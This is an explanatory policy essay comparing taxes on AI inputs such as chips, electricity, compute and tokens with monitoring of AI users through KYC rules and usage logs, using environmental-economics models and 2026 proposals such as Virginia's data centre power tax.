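# Taxing AI inputs or monitoring AI use: two regulatory strategies compared

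## The two strategies and the supply chain they act on

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through its inputs or its uses. An input-based instrument is a tax, fee, licence or cap on an input such as chips, electricity or computing power, and it applies regardless of what the AI is used for. Activity-based monitoring covers rules for identifying AI users, or for recording and examining what they do with AI.

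In practice, the two strategies differ in the information they require. A tax office needs only a meter reading and a rate to tax a data centre's electricity. The levy (any compulsory charge, whether the statute calls it a tax, a fee or a tariff) is the same whether the machines are modelling proteins or writing fraudulent emails. To catch the fraudulent emails by monitoring, somebody has to keep a record of who asked for them, and a person or a program has to read it.

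A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm that each extra unit of an activity does to others. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give two further reasons to tax AI: to share its gains and costs more evenly and to pay for its oversight. A tax can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

### From the user back to the chip

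Both strategies depend on someone in the industry keeping count of something, so it helps to know who already does. For example, an accountant might type a question about a lease into a bookkeeping program with a built-in AI assistant.

The facts that monitoring rules require are at the accountant's end of the chain, where someone uses the AI in a particular place for a particular purpose. Nobody would expect the accountant to file a return for each question, so the duty has to fall on a company further up the chain. The user's location also matters for tax. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) argues that the country where the users live should do the taxing, because programs and servers are much easier to move than a large population of consumers.

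The bookkeeping program is the application. Its maker has the accountant's details and the text of the exchange, and can keep both in a usage log, a stored record of requests, outputs or computing jobs tied to an account or system. The program then sends the question to a model built by another company, the developer. The developer may see only the bookkeeping company's account and nothing that identifies the accountant. Lawmakers who want to identify individual users therefore need records from the application's maker, though the developer's records may be enough if they only want total usage.

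Developers keep those totals in tokens, the usual unit of billing. A token is a small piece of text or other data, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or produces. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that the same sentence yields different numbers of tokens in different models, and that the count also changes with the language. Only the developer sees the whole process by which a model produces an answer. A developer that charges by the token has a reason to overstate the count to customers, and under a token tax it would have a reason to report a lower one to the tax office.

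Answering the accountant is an example of inference, the running of a finished model. The developer had already built the model through training, in which the model learned from vast amounts of data. Both training and inference use compute, or computing power. Engineers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations.

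Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that one training run takes far more compute than one answer, but that all the answers together take more than the training. They cite Google's estimate that inference made up 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and an Amazon estimate of 90 percent for its own cloud workload. On these figures, which are old, a charge on training alone would leave out most of the compute, while a charge on tokens sold, as Faivre and Cen observe, would miss the training that produced the model.

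All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it on their own hardware. If the bookkeeping company did this, it could answer the accountant from a machine in its own office, and the developer would have nothing to log and no tokens to bill.

More often the machines belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated this market when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. According to Irwin and colleagues, the largest providers already collect data on how much compute customers use and whether a job is training or inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud providers could act as intermediaries for regulators, considers three checks they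 could perform, which are verifying identities, classifying workloads and accounting for compute. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires the first of these, because it obliges a provider to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. But some large developers own their data centres, and a developer that rents from nobody has no outside supplier to confirm its figures.

Cloud providers depend on data centres, which in turn depend on power companies. Electricity and water are probably the easiest inputs in the chain to measure, since utilities already record how much is used. But a meter can't separate AI from a data centre's other work, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce a page of search results is AI-related if those results indirectly produce data that later trains a model.

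Chips are at the far end of the supply chain. They are physical objects with known specifications, and only one customer can use a chip at a time, whereas data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy once they are public. Few companies make the most advanced chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, in early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data centre processors. An authority that wants to count chips therefore has only a handful of companies to ask, at least until the chips begin to change owners.

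One project leaves a trace at each of these upstream points. Sastry and colleagues mention an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips. A customs officer could count the chips. The power company would see a draw of more than 25 megawatts, before cooling, which over a 100-day training run comes to roughly 61,000 megawatt-hours. The developer could report the arithmetic. Suppose, in round figures, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that the run achieves 40 percent of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

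20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

An official could hold all three numbers and still have no idea what the model was for.

| Point on the chain | Who could keep the count | Input-based instruments | Activity-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chip makers, importers, exporters | Tariffs, fees and licences on chips | Very little: sales records show buyers, not uses |
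| Data centre and power supplier | Utilities, data centre operators | Taxes or caps on electricity, water or equipment | Very little: meters show only volume |
| Cloud provider | Cloud companies | Taxes on rented compute | KYC rules, reports of large computing jobs |
| Model developer | Developers, with cloud companies as a check | Levies on training compute; token taxes, in part | KYC rules, usage logs, misuse detection |
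| Application | Software companies | Taxes on AI services, in part | Usage logs, misuse detection |
| User | No one directly | None directly, though prices may pass on the cost | The logs and identity checks describe this person |

### Instruments in between, and instruments together

The entries marked "in part" don't fit either column well. A token tax is based on how much people use AI, but the tax office doesn't need to know what anyone asked. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would class it as a tax on consumption. In *The future of tax policy*, they favour charging the final buyers of AI services and oppose taxes on compute and hardware, which they liken to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Collecting a token tax could still involve some monitoring. Under Irwin and colleagues' audit scheme, cloud companies would gather token-level usage data, with privacy protections, so that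 tax authorities could check what developers report.

A compute threshold mixes the two strategies in another way. Legal duties begin when training compute exceeds a set amount, so the trigger is an input, but the duties may include safety tests or reports unrelated to paying for compute. KYC rules for cloud customers likewise apply to the sale of an input and require the seller to collect information about the buyer.

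The two strategies partly compete politically. A legislature has limited time, and a company that must pay a levy, verify its customers and store their logs bears three sets of costs and can be expected to lobby against the most expensive. This competition is slightly weaker in the US Congress. Faivre and Cen note that major tax bills can pass there by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster. A levy might therefore pass in a year when a monitoring law could not, though that does not make it the better policy.

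A government can use both strategies. Faivre and Cen regard taxes as a complement to other oversight and suggest that the revenue could fund it. Sastry and colleagues, who approach the question in terms of security, expect rules on how people deploy AI to be part of any system for governing the most advanced models. But they argue that such rules cannot contain the most severe risks alone, because a single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute and is hard to find. They therefore propose overseeing development as well, through the compute it requires. Their argument supports tracking compute, but only indirectly supports taxing it.

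### How the debate grew

The idea of taxing AI is older than the current boom. Avi-Yonah said in 2024 that proposals to tax data and robots had been around for at least 15 years. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, a commentary from the US technology think tank ITIF, traces the idea of a compute tax to 2017, when Bill Gates proposed taxing robots. The reasoning was that robots would displace workers and the state would lose the tax revenue from their wages. Taxes on labour make up about three quarters of US federal tax receipts, according to Korinek and Lockwood.

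Regulators turned to compute out of concern about dangerous models and foreign access to computing power. In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered developers to report training runs above a compute threshold and moved to make cloud companies identify large foreign customers. Within months, Sastry and colleagues and *Governing Through the Cloud* gave fuller accounts of what regulators could learn from chips and cloud records. These efforts had little to do with payroll taxes, which may be why writers on AI taxes and writers on compute thresholds have so often worked on different problems.

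Proposals to tax AI returned in force in 2026. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) described many proposals, most with little detail. By late June, ideas in Washington ranged from taxes on tokens to an excise on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported on a bill to enact a token tax in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Of the 34 entries in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), published a month later, 12 fall on data centres or chips, 10 fall on AI companies and their products, and the rest concern data, automation or the tax system at large.

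In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complained in August that the debate had moved on to which tax to choose before settling basic questions about what the tax was for. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to monitoring, because a proposal to "know who is using AI" can leave open what anyone would do with that knowledge.

### Four tests

Comparing such different instruments requires asking the same questions about each. Enforceability concerns whether an authority can define what it counts, identify the responsible party and catch false reports. For many AI taxes, the thing being taxed is hard to define. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?" and had the same doubt about tokens. The responsible party can also be hard to identify, since the party that owes a tax, the one that remits it and the one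 that bears its cost may be three different companies. Monitoring rules face a similar difficulty when a customer turns out to be a reseller with customers of its own.

Evasion means escaping a rule illegally, for instance with forged identity papers or a false token count. Avoidance means legally rearranging a company's affairs so that the rule no longer applies. ITIF expects a US compute tax to send investment abroad, which would be avoidance. Switching from a monitored service to an open-weight model on private machines would also be avoidance if the law covers only services. The same test should cover both evasion and avoidance because the harm continues in either case.

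Privacy cost is what the state, or a company acting on its orders, learns about people and firms by applying a rule. A usage log might contain an accountant's question, the client's name and the terms of a lease, whereas an electricity bill shows only how heavily a data centre is used.

The two strategies also differ in which harms they can target. A levy on electricity addresses the strain on power grids, but it taxes the question about the lease and a fraudster's request of the same size equally. Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, because a price implies that some amount of the harm is acceptable if someone pays for it. Monitoring can single out the fraudster if someone recognises the fraud in the log, but it doesn't help a household near the data centre whose electricity bill has gone up.

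## When taxing an input beats watching an activity

Environmental economists were comparing these two strategies long before anyone proposed a tax on compute. Their usual example is the car. A corrective tax on exhaust fumes would charge drivers for the harm their own cars do, which would require measuring each car's emissions reliably. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023) report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that roadside sensors misjudge individual cars and that drivers find ways around scheduled tests when money depends on the result. They believe that no government has ever taxed air pollution from vehicles directly. Petrol is much easier to tax because every pump measures how much is sold.

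### Taxing petrol instead of exhaust

Fullerton and West (2002), in *Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax on Emissions?*, showed that taxes on petrol and on features of the car can replace a tax on emissions if all drivers are identical. A driver can pollute less by driving less, choosing a smaller engine or fitting better pollution controls. Flat taxes on petrol and engine size, combined with a subsidy for pollution controls, put the right price on each of these choices. Drivers then behave as they would under a tax on emissions, without anyone having to measure their exhaust.

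Flat rates no longer work when drivers differ. A litre of petrol does more harm in an old car with a worn-out catalytic converter than in a new one, but both drivers pay the same tax on it. Fullerton and West show that a petrol tax set separately for each vehicle could still match the ideal, as could a vehicle tax that depends on each car's mileage. But the tax office would then need to know which car was filling up or how far it had gone, which is partway to monitoring drivers.

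The same two economists had already estimated how far the flat rates fall short of an ideal tax on emissions, in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution* (2000). They matched the cars of 1,261 people in a US spending survey to emissions data from California. A petrol tax alone achieved 62 percent of the gain from the ideal tax. The best combination of flat taxes on petrol, engine size and the car's age achieved 71 percent.

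Later results were less encouraging. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that even the best petrol tax removes less than a third of the economic loss from vehicle pollution. The two studies used different cars, years and methods, so neither figure is a general rule, but they differ enough that nobody should assume a tax on a related input will capture most of the benefit.

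A tax can also miss its target by rewarding only one way of reducing harm. Under a tax on pollution, a factory saves money by polluting less per unit of output, such as by fitting a scrubber. The tax also raises the product's price, so customers buy less of it. A tax on the factory's output reduces sales too, but gives the factory no reason to fit the scrubber. *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, a study by Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), estimates that, starting from no tax, a small tax on emissions produces more than twice the gain of a small tax on output. The gap is wider when producers can switch to cleaner methods more easily.

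The factor of two depends on assumed values for how readily producers and consumers adapt, and the three economists note that a tax on an input would need a different model. But a compute tax has the same weakness, because it rewards a developer for using less compute and not for screening out fraud. If the screening program runs on compute, using it raises the developer's tax.

A tax on output is cruder than a tax on emissions, but it has some advantages. Fullerton and colleagues found that the government doesn't need to set the output tax low to allow for its crudeness. In their main example, the best output tax is 12 percent, and the best available emissions tax would raise the product's price by the same percentage. The output tax is also easier to run. Officials can estimate the pollution per unit of output once and then count units, whereas an emissions tax requires them to keep measuring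 emissions.

### What a uniform tax loses

The loss from a uniform tax depends on how much users differ. Suppose each unit of compute a person uses does h dollars of harm to others, and the person uses k fewer units for every dollar added to the price. A tax of t dollars per unit then reduces use by kt units and avoids hkt dollars of harm.

The user loses something too. The first unit given up was barely worth its old price, and the last was worth almost t dollars more than that, so the average sacrifice is t/2 per unit. (The tax that the user still pays is not a loss to society, because the government receives it.) The net gain is

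hkt − ½kt².

This is largest when t equals h, where it comes to ½kh². If the government instead charges everyone the average harm, h̄, the gain from this user falls short of the maximum by

½kh² − (hkh̄ − ½kh̄²) = ½k(h − h̄)².

The average of (h − h̄)² across all users is the variance of h, so the loss per user is

½ · k · Var(h).

Users who do less harm than average give up compute that was worth having, while those who do more still use too much. The formula squares each user's distance from the average, so a few extreme users can account for most of the loss.

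*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) derives a more general version of the formula above, for a market in which each product does a different amount of harm. Treating each user as a product gives the formula above. The paper also covers the case where officials can't observe the harm itself but can observe something related to it, such as a data centre's location. If location explains 70 percent of the variance in harm, a tax that varies with location recovers 70 percent of the loss.

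In practice, a rule based on an imperfect measure can achieve a large or small share of the possible gain. US fuel-economy rules treat two car models with the same rating alike, even if one typically lasts much longer and burns far more fuel over its life. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the rules achieve only a quarter to a third of the gain available from a policy that also accounts for how long cars last. When they looked instead at the errors in an older fuel-economy test, they found that rules relying on it still achieved more than 95 percent of the possible gain, because the test, though noisy, measured roughly the right thing.

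Monitoring is therefore worthwhile if it costs less per user than the part of the loss it recovers. That cost includes staff, storage, lost privacy and the damage from false alarms.

The formula assumes that every user has the same k, that the tax drives nobody's use to zero, and that harm is unrelated to k. It also assumes that harm per unit is fixed and that use responds linearly to price. If k varies but is unrelated to harm, the formula still works with the average k. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) shows that when k and harm are related, the best uniform tax is an average of the harms that gives more weight to users who respond more to price. Suppose half of all users do $0.12 of harm per unit and have a k of 15, while the other half do $0.08 and have a k of 5. The plain average is $0.10, but the best uniform tax is $0.11.

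According to NBER's *Gasoline Taxation and Air Pollution* (2013), a summary of an early version of Knittel and Sandler's study, people with dirtier cars respond much more to fuel prices, which raises the estimated health benefits of a petrol tax by 90 percent. People who misuse AI probably respond less to price than ordinary users do. Compute may be a small part of a fraudster's costs, so a higher price would discourage ordinary users first.

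### Power costs and misuse

Suppose that each unit of compute adds to other customers' electricity costs. The harm is $0.08 per unit in half of cases and $0.12 in the other half, and k is 10. The average is $0.10, every user is $0.02 away from it, and the variance is 0.0004. A uniform tax of $0.10 therefore loses

½ × 10 × 0.0004 = $0.002 per user.

The uniform tax gains $0.05 per user, about 96 percent of the $0.052 that individually set taxes would gain. To be worthwhile, identifying which users impose the higher cost would have to cost less than a fifth of a cent per user.

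This result depends on the narrow spread of harms. If the harm were $0.02 or $0.18, the average would still be $0.10, but the loss would be 16 times as large, at $0.032 per user, and the uniform tax would achieve only 61 percent of the possible gain. Electricity costs can vary a lot by the hour. Jacobsen and colleagues found that realistic tariffs with different rates for different times recover only a modest fraction of the gain from prices that follow costs hour by hour. Reading the meter more often might be worthwhile for a levy on data centres, and it still would not require anyone to look at what the machines were doing.

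Misuse is a different case. Suppose one user in 100,000 does $1 million of harm and everyone, including this person, uses 10 units. The misuser's harm is $100,000 per unit, while the average across all users is $1 per unit. At a tax of $1 per unit, everyone pays about $10, which is a trivial expense for someone planning a crime on this scale.

With these numbers, the formula gives an absurd answer. The variance is about 100,000, so even with a k of only 0.1, the loss would be about $5,000 per user. But the total harm is $1 million, or $10 per user, and the loss from a policy can't exceed the harm it could have prevented.

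The error comes from assuming that nobody's use falls to zero. With a k of 0.1, the formula predicts that a tax of $100,000 per unit would make the misuser cut back by 10,000 units, but the misuser uses only 10. It therefore counts the benefit of removing 9,990 units that never existed. The other assumptions fail too. A criminal expecting a large payoff won't respond to a dollar of tax as a student would, and the harm may come all at once when an attack succeeds rather than evenly with each unit.

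It is better to judge monitoring here by comparing its costs with the $10 of expected harm per user. A system that stopped every such misuser would be worth up to $10 per user, and one that stopped half of them would be worth $5. If keeping and reading the records for the second system cost $2 per user and people valued the lost privacy at $1, that would leave $2 per user for the cost of false alarms. The value of monitoring depends as much on how rare misusers are as on how much harm each one does. If only one user in 10 million did the same $1 million of harm, stopping all of it would be worth 10 cents per user, and few monitoring systems would be worth their cost.

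### Taxing goods that firms use

Many people who want to tax AI care more about raising revenue than correcting a harm. Economists have a standard objection to raising revenue from intermediate goods, which firms use to make other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should leave such goods untaxed however much revenue it needs.

Suppose a bookkeeping company can sort a client's records with $10 of compute or $12 of labour. Without a tax, it uses compute. A 30 percent tax raises the cost of compute to $13, so the company switches to labour. The government collects nothing, and the job now uses $2 more of the economy's resources. The government could have let the company use the cheaper method and taxed the finished service instead. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that an arrangement like this is always available if the government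 can tax final goods at whatever rates it likes and tax away pure profits. If it can't tax some final goods, a tax on an input may be a useful substitute.

Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) applies the theorem to AI, as Korinek and Lockwood do when they compare a compute tax to a tax on steel. Compute is used for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it would make all of them more expensive.

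But the theorem concerns taxes that raise revenue, and it allows taxes that correct a harm to outsiders. In the bookkeeping example, suppose the computing for this job adds $3 to the electricity bills of the data centre's neighbours. The true cost of the compute is then $13, and a $3 tax makes the company choose the method that is cheaper overall. A $5 tax would need another justification for the remaining $2.

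Economic Forces accepts the principle but doubts that it supports a compute tax. Each firm that buys chips may help make them cheaper for others, and new uses of AI may benefit people who didn't pay for them. These benefits would be a reason for a subsidy. The newsletter is wary of claims that AI has huge hidden benefits or huge hidden costs, because such claims are easy to make. This is a good reason to tie a corrective tax to a harm that somebody can estimate. Higher electricity bills are probably such a harm, but an average figure for all future misuse would be close to guesswork.

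### Caps and standards

In the examples so far, each unit of compute does the same harm no matter how much others are using. But on a power grid, an extra megawatt of demand does little harm when there is spare capacity and a great deal when the lines are full.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared taxes and caps for a regulator who is unsure how much people value what they are using. A tax fixes the price, so use rises if demand is higher than expected. Under a cap, the quantity is fixed, and people would have to go without some valuable uses instead.

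Weitzman found that the better choice depends on two slopes. One is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises as total use grows. Call it b, in dollars per unit. The other is how quickly the value of an extra unit falls, which is 1/k if k now describes the whole market. If σ² is the variance in what users turn out to be willing to pay, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

½ · k · σ² · (1 − bk).

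Let b be the amount by which the harm from an extra unit rises with each unit in use. With a k of 10, the tax is better if b is below $0.10. If b is $0.02, the government should set a price. If b is $0.50, a cap is safer, because a mistake about demand would be very costly.

A regulator can tax or cap a data centre's electricity without knowing what its customers are doing. A ban on one kind of use amounts to a cap of zero, but enforcing it requires someone to distinguish that use from all the others.

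Governments have mostly dealt with exhaust by limiting how much new cars may emit per mile. Officials can enforce these limits by testing the cars, without taxing fuel or tracking drivers. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found that emissions per mile from new US vehicles have fallen by more than 99 percent since standards began in 1967, and that the standards caused between half and all of the decline. Volkswagen's cheating showed that the testing also needs policing. The standards do little about old cars, which produce most of the pollution, and stricter rules for new cars encourage people to keep old ones longer. A safety standard for new AI models would have a similar gap if people could keep running older open-weight models.

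### Detection and fines

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every offender. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If an offence does $1 million of harm and the authorities catch one offender in ten, a $10 million fine makes the expected penalty equal the harm. Investigations are expensive and fines are cheap to collect, so on this reasoning a government should check a few people and fine them heavily.

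Occasional audits with large penalties could work well against companies that under-report a levy. If a tax office audits one company in 50, it could charge a little over 50 times the unpaid tax, so that cheating would lose money on average. Few companies would have to open their records in any given year.

Fines work less well against people who can't pay. Suppose that a fraudster expects to make $20,000 and owns $50,000. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected fine is at most $5,000, however large the legal fine. For a fine to deter this person, the authorities would have to catch at least 40 percent of such offenders. Becker recognised that some offenders can't pay and that governments need other punishments for them, such as prison, which costs both the offender and the state far more than a fine. Prison also does little to deter an anonymous offender in a country that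 won't cooperate. Monitoring has to stop such offenders before they do harm. Reading a log a month later may help investigators understand the crime, but it won't recover any of the $1 million.

A government could instead fine a company that can pay, such as the cloud provider or developer whose service the offender used. The company then has a reason to watch its customers, and it will probably pass the cost on to all of them.

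Becker's model only partly explains why people obey rules. Fullerton and Wolverton (2003), in *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*, cite evidence that US pulp and paper mills complied with environmental rules about 75 percent of the time between 1982 and 1985, despite weak enforcement. They also cite a 1979 government report in which only 200 of 921 polluters thought to be complying actually were. Unlike an anonymous user with a stolen credit card, AI developers resemble the mills in some ways, since they have premises, staff and reputations to protect.

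### Presuming harm and refunding clean use

A government can combine the two strategies by taxing everyone as if they were doing harm, then refunding those who show that they are not. The tax is called a presumptive tax. In *Taxing bads by taxing goods*, Eskeland and Devarajan (1996) use the term for taxes on outputs or polluting inputs that target the pollution presumed to come with them. They recommend combining these taxes with measures that reduce the pollution per unit.

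Eskeland's *A Presumptive Pigovian Tax* (1994) describes a plan to combine a petrol tax with rules requiring cleaner cars in Mexico City. The rules would reduce the pollution from each trip, and the tax would reduce the number of trips. Without the petrol tax, the same cut in emissions would have cost 24 percent more.

Fullerton and Wolverton proposed the refund in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*. A familiar example is the deposit on a drinks bottle. Every buyer pays the deposit, and anyone who returns the bottle gets it back, so someone who litters has in effect paid a tax on littering. Officials don't have to catch anyone, because people who want the refund bring back the bottle as proof. In their basic model, Fullerton and Wolverton prove that combining the tax and the refund gives people the same incentives as a direct tax on the harm, because the refund cancels the tax on clean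 behaviour and leaves only dirty behaviour taxed.

Sweden has used this approach for air pollution. As Fullerton and colleagues describe, large heat and power producers paid a charge on their nitrogen oxide emissions. The government assumed an above-average emissions rate for any producer without measuring equipment, which gave cleaner producers a reason to install a meter. It returned the revenue to producers according to how much energy they supplied. Sweden also taxed the sulphur in fuel and refunded firms that proved they had removed a significant amount of it from their exhaust.

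A government could do something similar with compute. It might charge everyone the higher rate from the power example, $0.12 per unit, and refund $0.04 to users who prove that their computing takes place where it costs the grid less. Users could then choose whether to be monitored. A law firm that wants to keep its records private could pay the full rate, and a company with nothing sensitive in its records could claim the refund.

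But users might spend far too much on proof. A user with 100 units could claim about $4, so they would have reason to spend up to $4 on certificates and auditors. Charging that user the right rate benefits society by only ½ × 10 × 0.04², or $0.008. The rest of the refund just moves money from the government to the user. A refund would make sense only if proof were almost free, for instance because a cloud provider already recorded where each job ran.

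Proving where a job ran is also much easier than proving it was harmless. Someone claiming a refund can present a returned bottle or an invoice for a scrubber as physical evidence, but an AI user has nothing similar to show that they did not commit fraud. They would have to hand over logs for someone to examine, which would make the refund a payment for accepting monitoring. A careful criminal could also hand over logs that look clean.

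In the misuse example, if a tax of $1 per unit were fully refundable, honest users would lose only the time and effort of claiming it back. The misuser would forfeit $10, which would deter them no more than before. To deter someone who expected to gain $20,000, the refundable tax would have to be about that much per user. All 100,000 users would have to pay it in advance, which would tie up $2 billion to prevent $1 million of harm.

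## Levies on electricity, data centres and training compute

Virginia, which Fortune (2026) describes as the world's largest data hub, began taxing its data centres' electricity in July 2026. *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* (Donnellan, 2026) reports that the state's governor calls this the first statewide US tax on data centre energy use.

### Virginia's electricity tax

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour for two years. The tax covers buildings that mainly store, manage and process digital data and whose power and cooling equipment has a capacity of at least one megawatt. Buildings that mainly provide internet access or communications services are exempt. The text does not mention AI, so the same rate applies to storing a bank's records and training an AI model.

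The utility account holder owes the tax. The electricity supplier adds it to the bill as a separate line, and the State Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, collects the money each month. Data centres that generate their own power pay the same rate. Their operators send the commission a monthly return and report their usage every quarter to the Department of Environmental Quality, which checks the figures with the commission.

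The state can keep at most $600 million a year. Anything above that, less administrative costs, goes back to operators the following year in proportion to what they paid. Donnellan calculates that the industry would reach the cap by using 54.5 terawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant load of about 6.2 gigawatts. A data centre running at 90 percent of its 100-megawatt maximum load would pay about $8.7 million a year before any refund.

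Above the cap, the industry's total bill stays the same however much more power it uses, but each operator still has some reason to save. If Q is the industry's total use and s is one operator's share, an extra kilowatt-hour adds this much to the operator's bill after refunds, ignoring administrative costs:

($600 million ÷ Q) × (1 − s).

If the industry used 80 terawatt-hours, an operator that used a quarter of it would pay about 0.56 cents for an extra kilowatt-hour instead of 1.1 cents.

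Virginia is still far from the cap. In October, Scott (2026) reported in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* that the tax had raised about $26 million of the roughly $100 million expected for July and August. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million corresponds to an average load of 1.6 gigawatts. Late returns or slow billing could explain the shortfall, since the tax took effect nine days after the legislature passed it and the first payments fell due in September. In that case, the state will collect the rest later. It will collect less than expected if the forecast was too high or if operators are disputing whether their buildings qualify.

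Virginia's levy is poorly designed as a corrective tax. Donnellan points out that the rate does not vary by time or place, and is the same for on-site solar power as for grid power. An operator that moved its work from a hot afternoon to the middle of the night would pay the same tax, even though the change would help the grid.

Other rules match charges more closely to the costs that data centres impose on the grid. According to Axios' *How Virginia is trying to keep data centers off your power bill* (2026), one Virginia bill would shift some capacity and connection costs from all customers of the utility Dominion to its heaviest users. Regulators estimated that this would cut a household's monthly bill by about $5.50. In Ohio, as Faivre and Cen describe, large data centres must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Utilities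 have to build for the demand that operators forecast, and other customers may have to pay if that demand never arrives. Unlike a tax on electricity used, a tax on reserved capacity would give operators a similar reason to forecast accurately.

Representative Andrea Salinas's bill before Congress, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would create a federal version of Virginia's tax. It would charge 1 cent per kWh at data centres above one megawatt. The bill imposes the tax on "each data center" and doesn't specify whether the owner, operator or tenant has to pay.

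### What a levy adds to the price of computing

Virginia's rate came out of a budget compromise. In 2024, Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, economists at the International Monetary Fund, proposed a rate based on the harm from carbon emissions and air pollution. It was $0.052 per kWh for data centres, nearly five times Virginia's rate, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). Bornstein and Bedi object that a broad tax would penalise data centres that run on clean energy. The objection is fair, because a data centre supplied by a wind farm would be taxed for pollution it didn't cause. A tax on the fuel that power stations burn would avoid this problem.

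Even a much higher rate than Virginia's adds little to the price of computing. An advanced AI chip, together with its share of the server and the cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. A levy of 3 cents per kWh therefore costs

1.4 × $0.03 = $0.042 per hour.

Virginia's rate adds about 1.5 cents an hour, and the rate from the IMF study would add 7.3 cents.

If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the 3-cent levy raises the price by 1.4 percent. Rental prices vary with demand, but over time they have to cover the cost of the hardware. Bornstein and Bedi value an Nvidia H100 at $30,000, or about 86 cents an hour over four years of constant use. The levy is only about 5 percent of even that lower figure.

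The levy on a 100-day training run using 20,000 such chips comes to about $2 million. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost $144 million. A developer that can afford the rent is unlikely to cancel the run because of the levy, though it might drop a few experiments that were barely worth doing.

The levy is more likely to affect how operators build and equip their data centres. According to Donnellan, an operator that permanently cuts its load by one megawatt saves about $96,000 a year under Virginia's tax. With a tax of 3 cents per kWh, it would save about $263,000, which might help pay for better cooling or persuade it to retire old chips sooner.

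An electricity levy would do little to deter misuse. Bornstein and Bedi cite estimates that a chatbot request uses between 0.24 and 0.34 watt-hours. At 0.3 watt-hours, a levy of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $9 to the cost of a million requests. Long tasks use much more electricity, but even if each request used 100 times as much, a fraudster would pay only $900 extra for the million.

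### Wyden's tax on receipts

In August 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's finance committee, proposed taxing data centres' revenue instead of their electricity. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would charge operators a "low single-digit rate" on gross receipts, meaning all their revenue from the data centre before costs.

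A tax on receipts from renting out computing power could raise more than an electricity levy. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a 3 percent tax takes 9 cents, more than twice as much as the 3-cent power levy. But receipts are harder to measure than electricity. A company that trains models in its own data centre may have no receipts from it, and one that rents computing power to a business it partly owns can set an artificially low price.

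The staff propose a minimum figure for receipts, based on the operator's costs. The tax office would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, then add a profit margin. The operator would pay tax on this figure or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater. For example, if the costs were $800 million and the margin was 25 percent, the minimum would be $1 billion, and a 3 percent tax on it would be $30 million.

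The minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets and to any data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Smaller companies' bills would fall in proportion to the share of their equipment that dates from before 2024. The proposal exempts internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments of companies that don't sell AI or cloud services, and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies.

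Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, argue in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a low tax rate on receipts can be a very high rate on profit. They calculate that a 4 percent tax could take 40 percent or even 200 percent of a company's net income. For example, a company with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million would pay $4 million of its $10 million profit. If its costs were $98 million, the tax would be twice its profit. A company with thin margins would have to raise its prices or close, while a very profitable one would be little affected.

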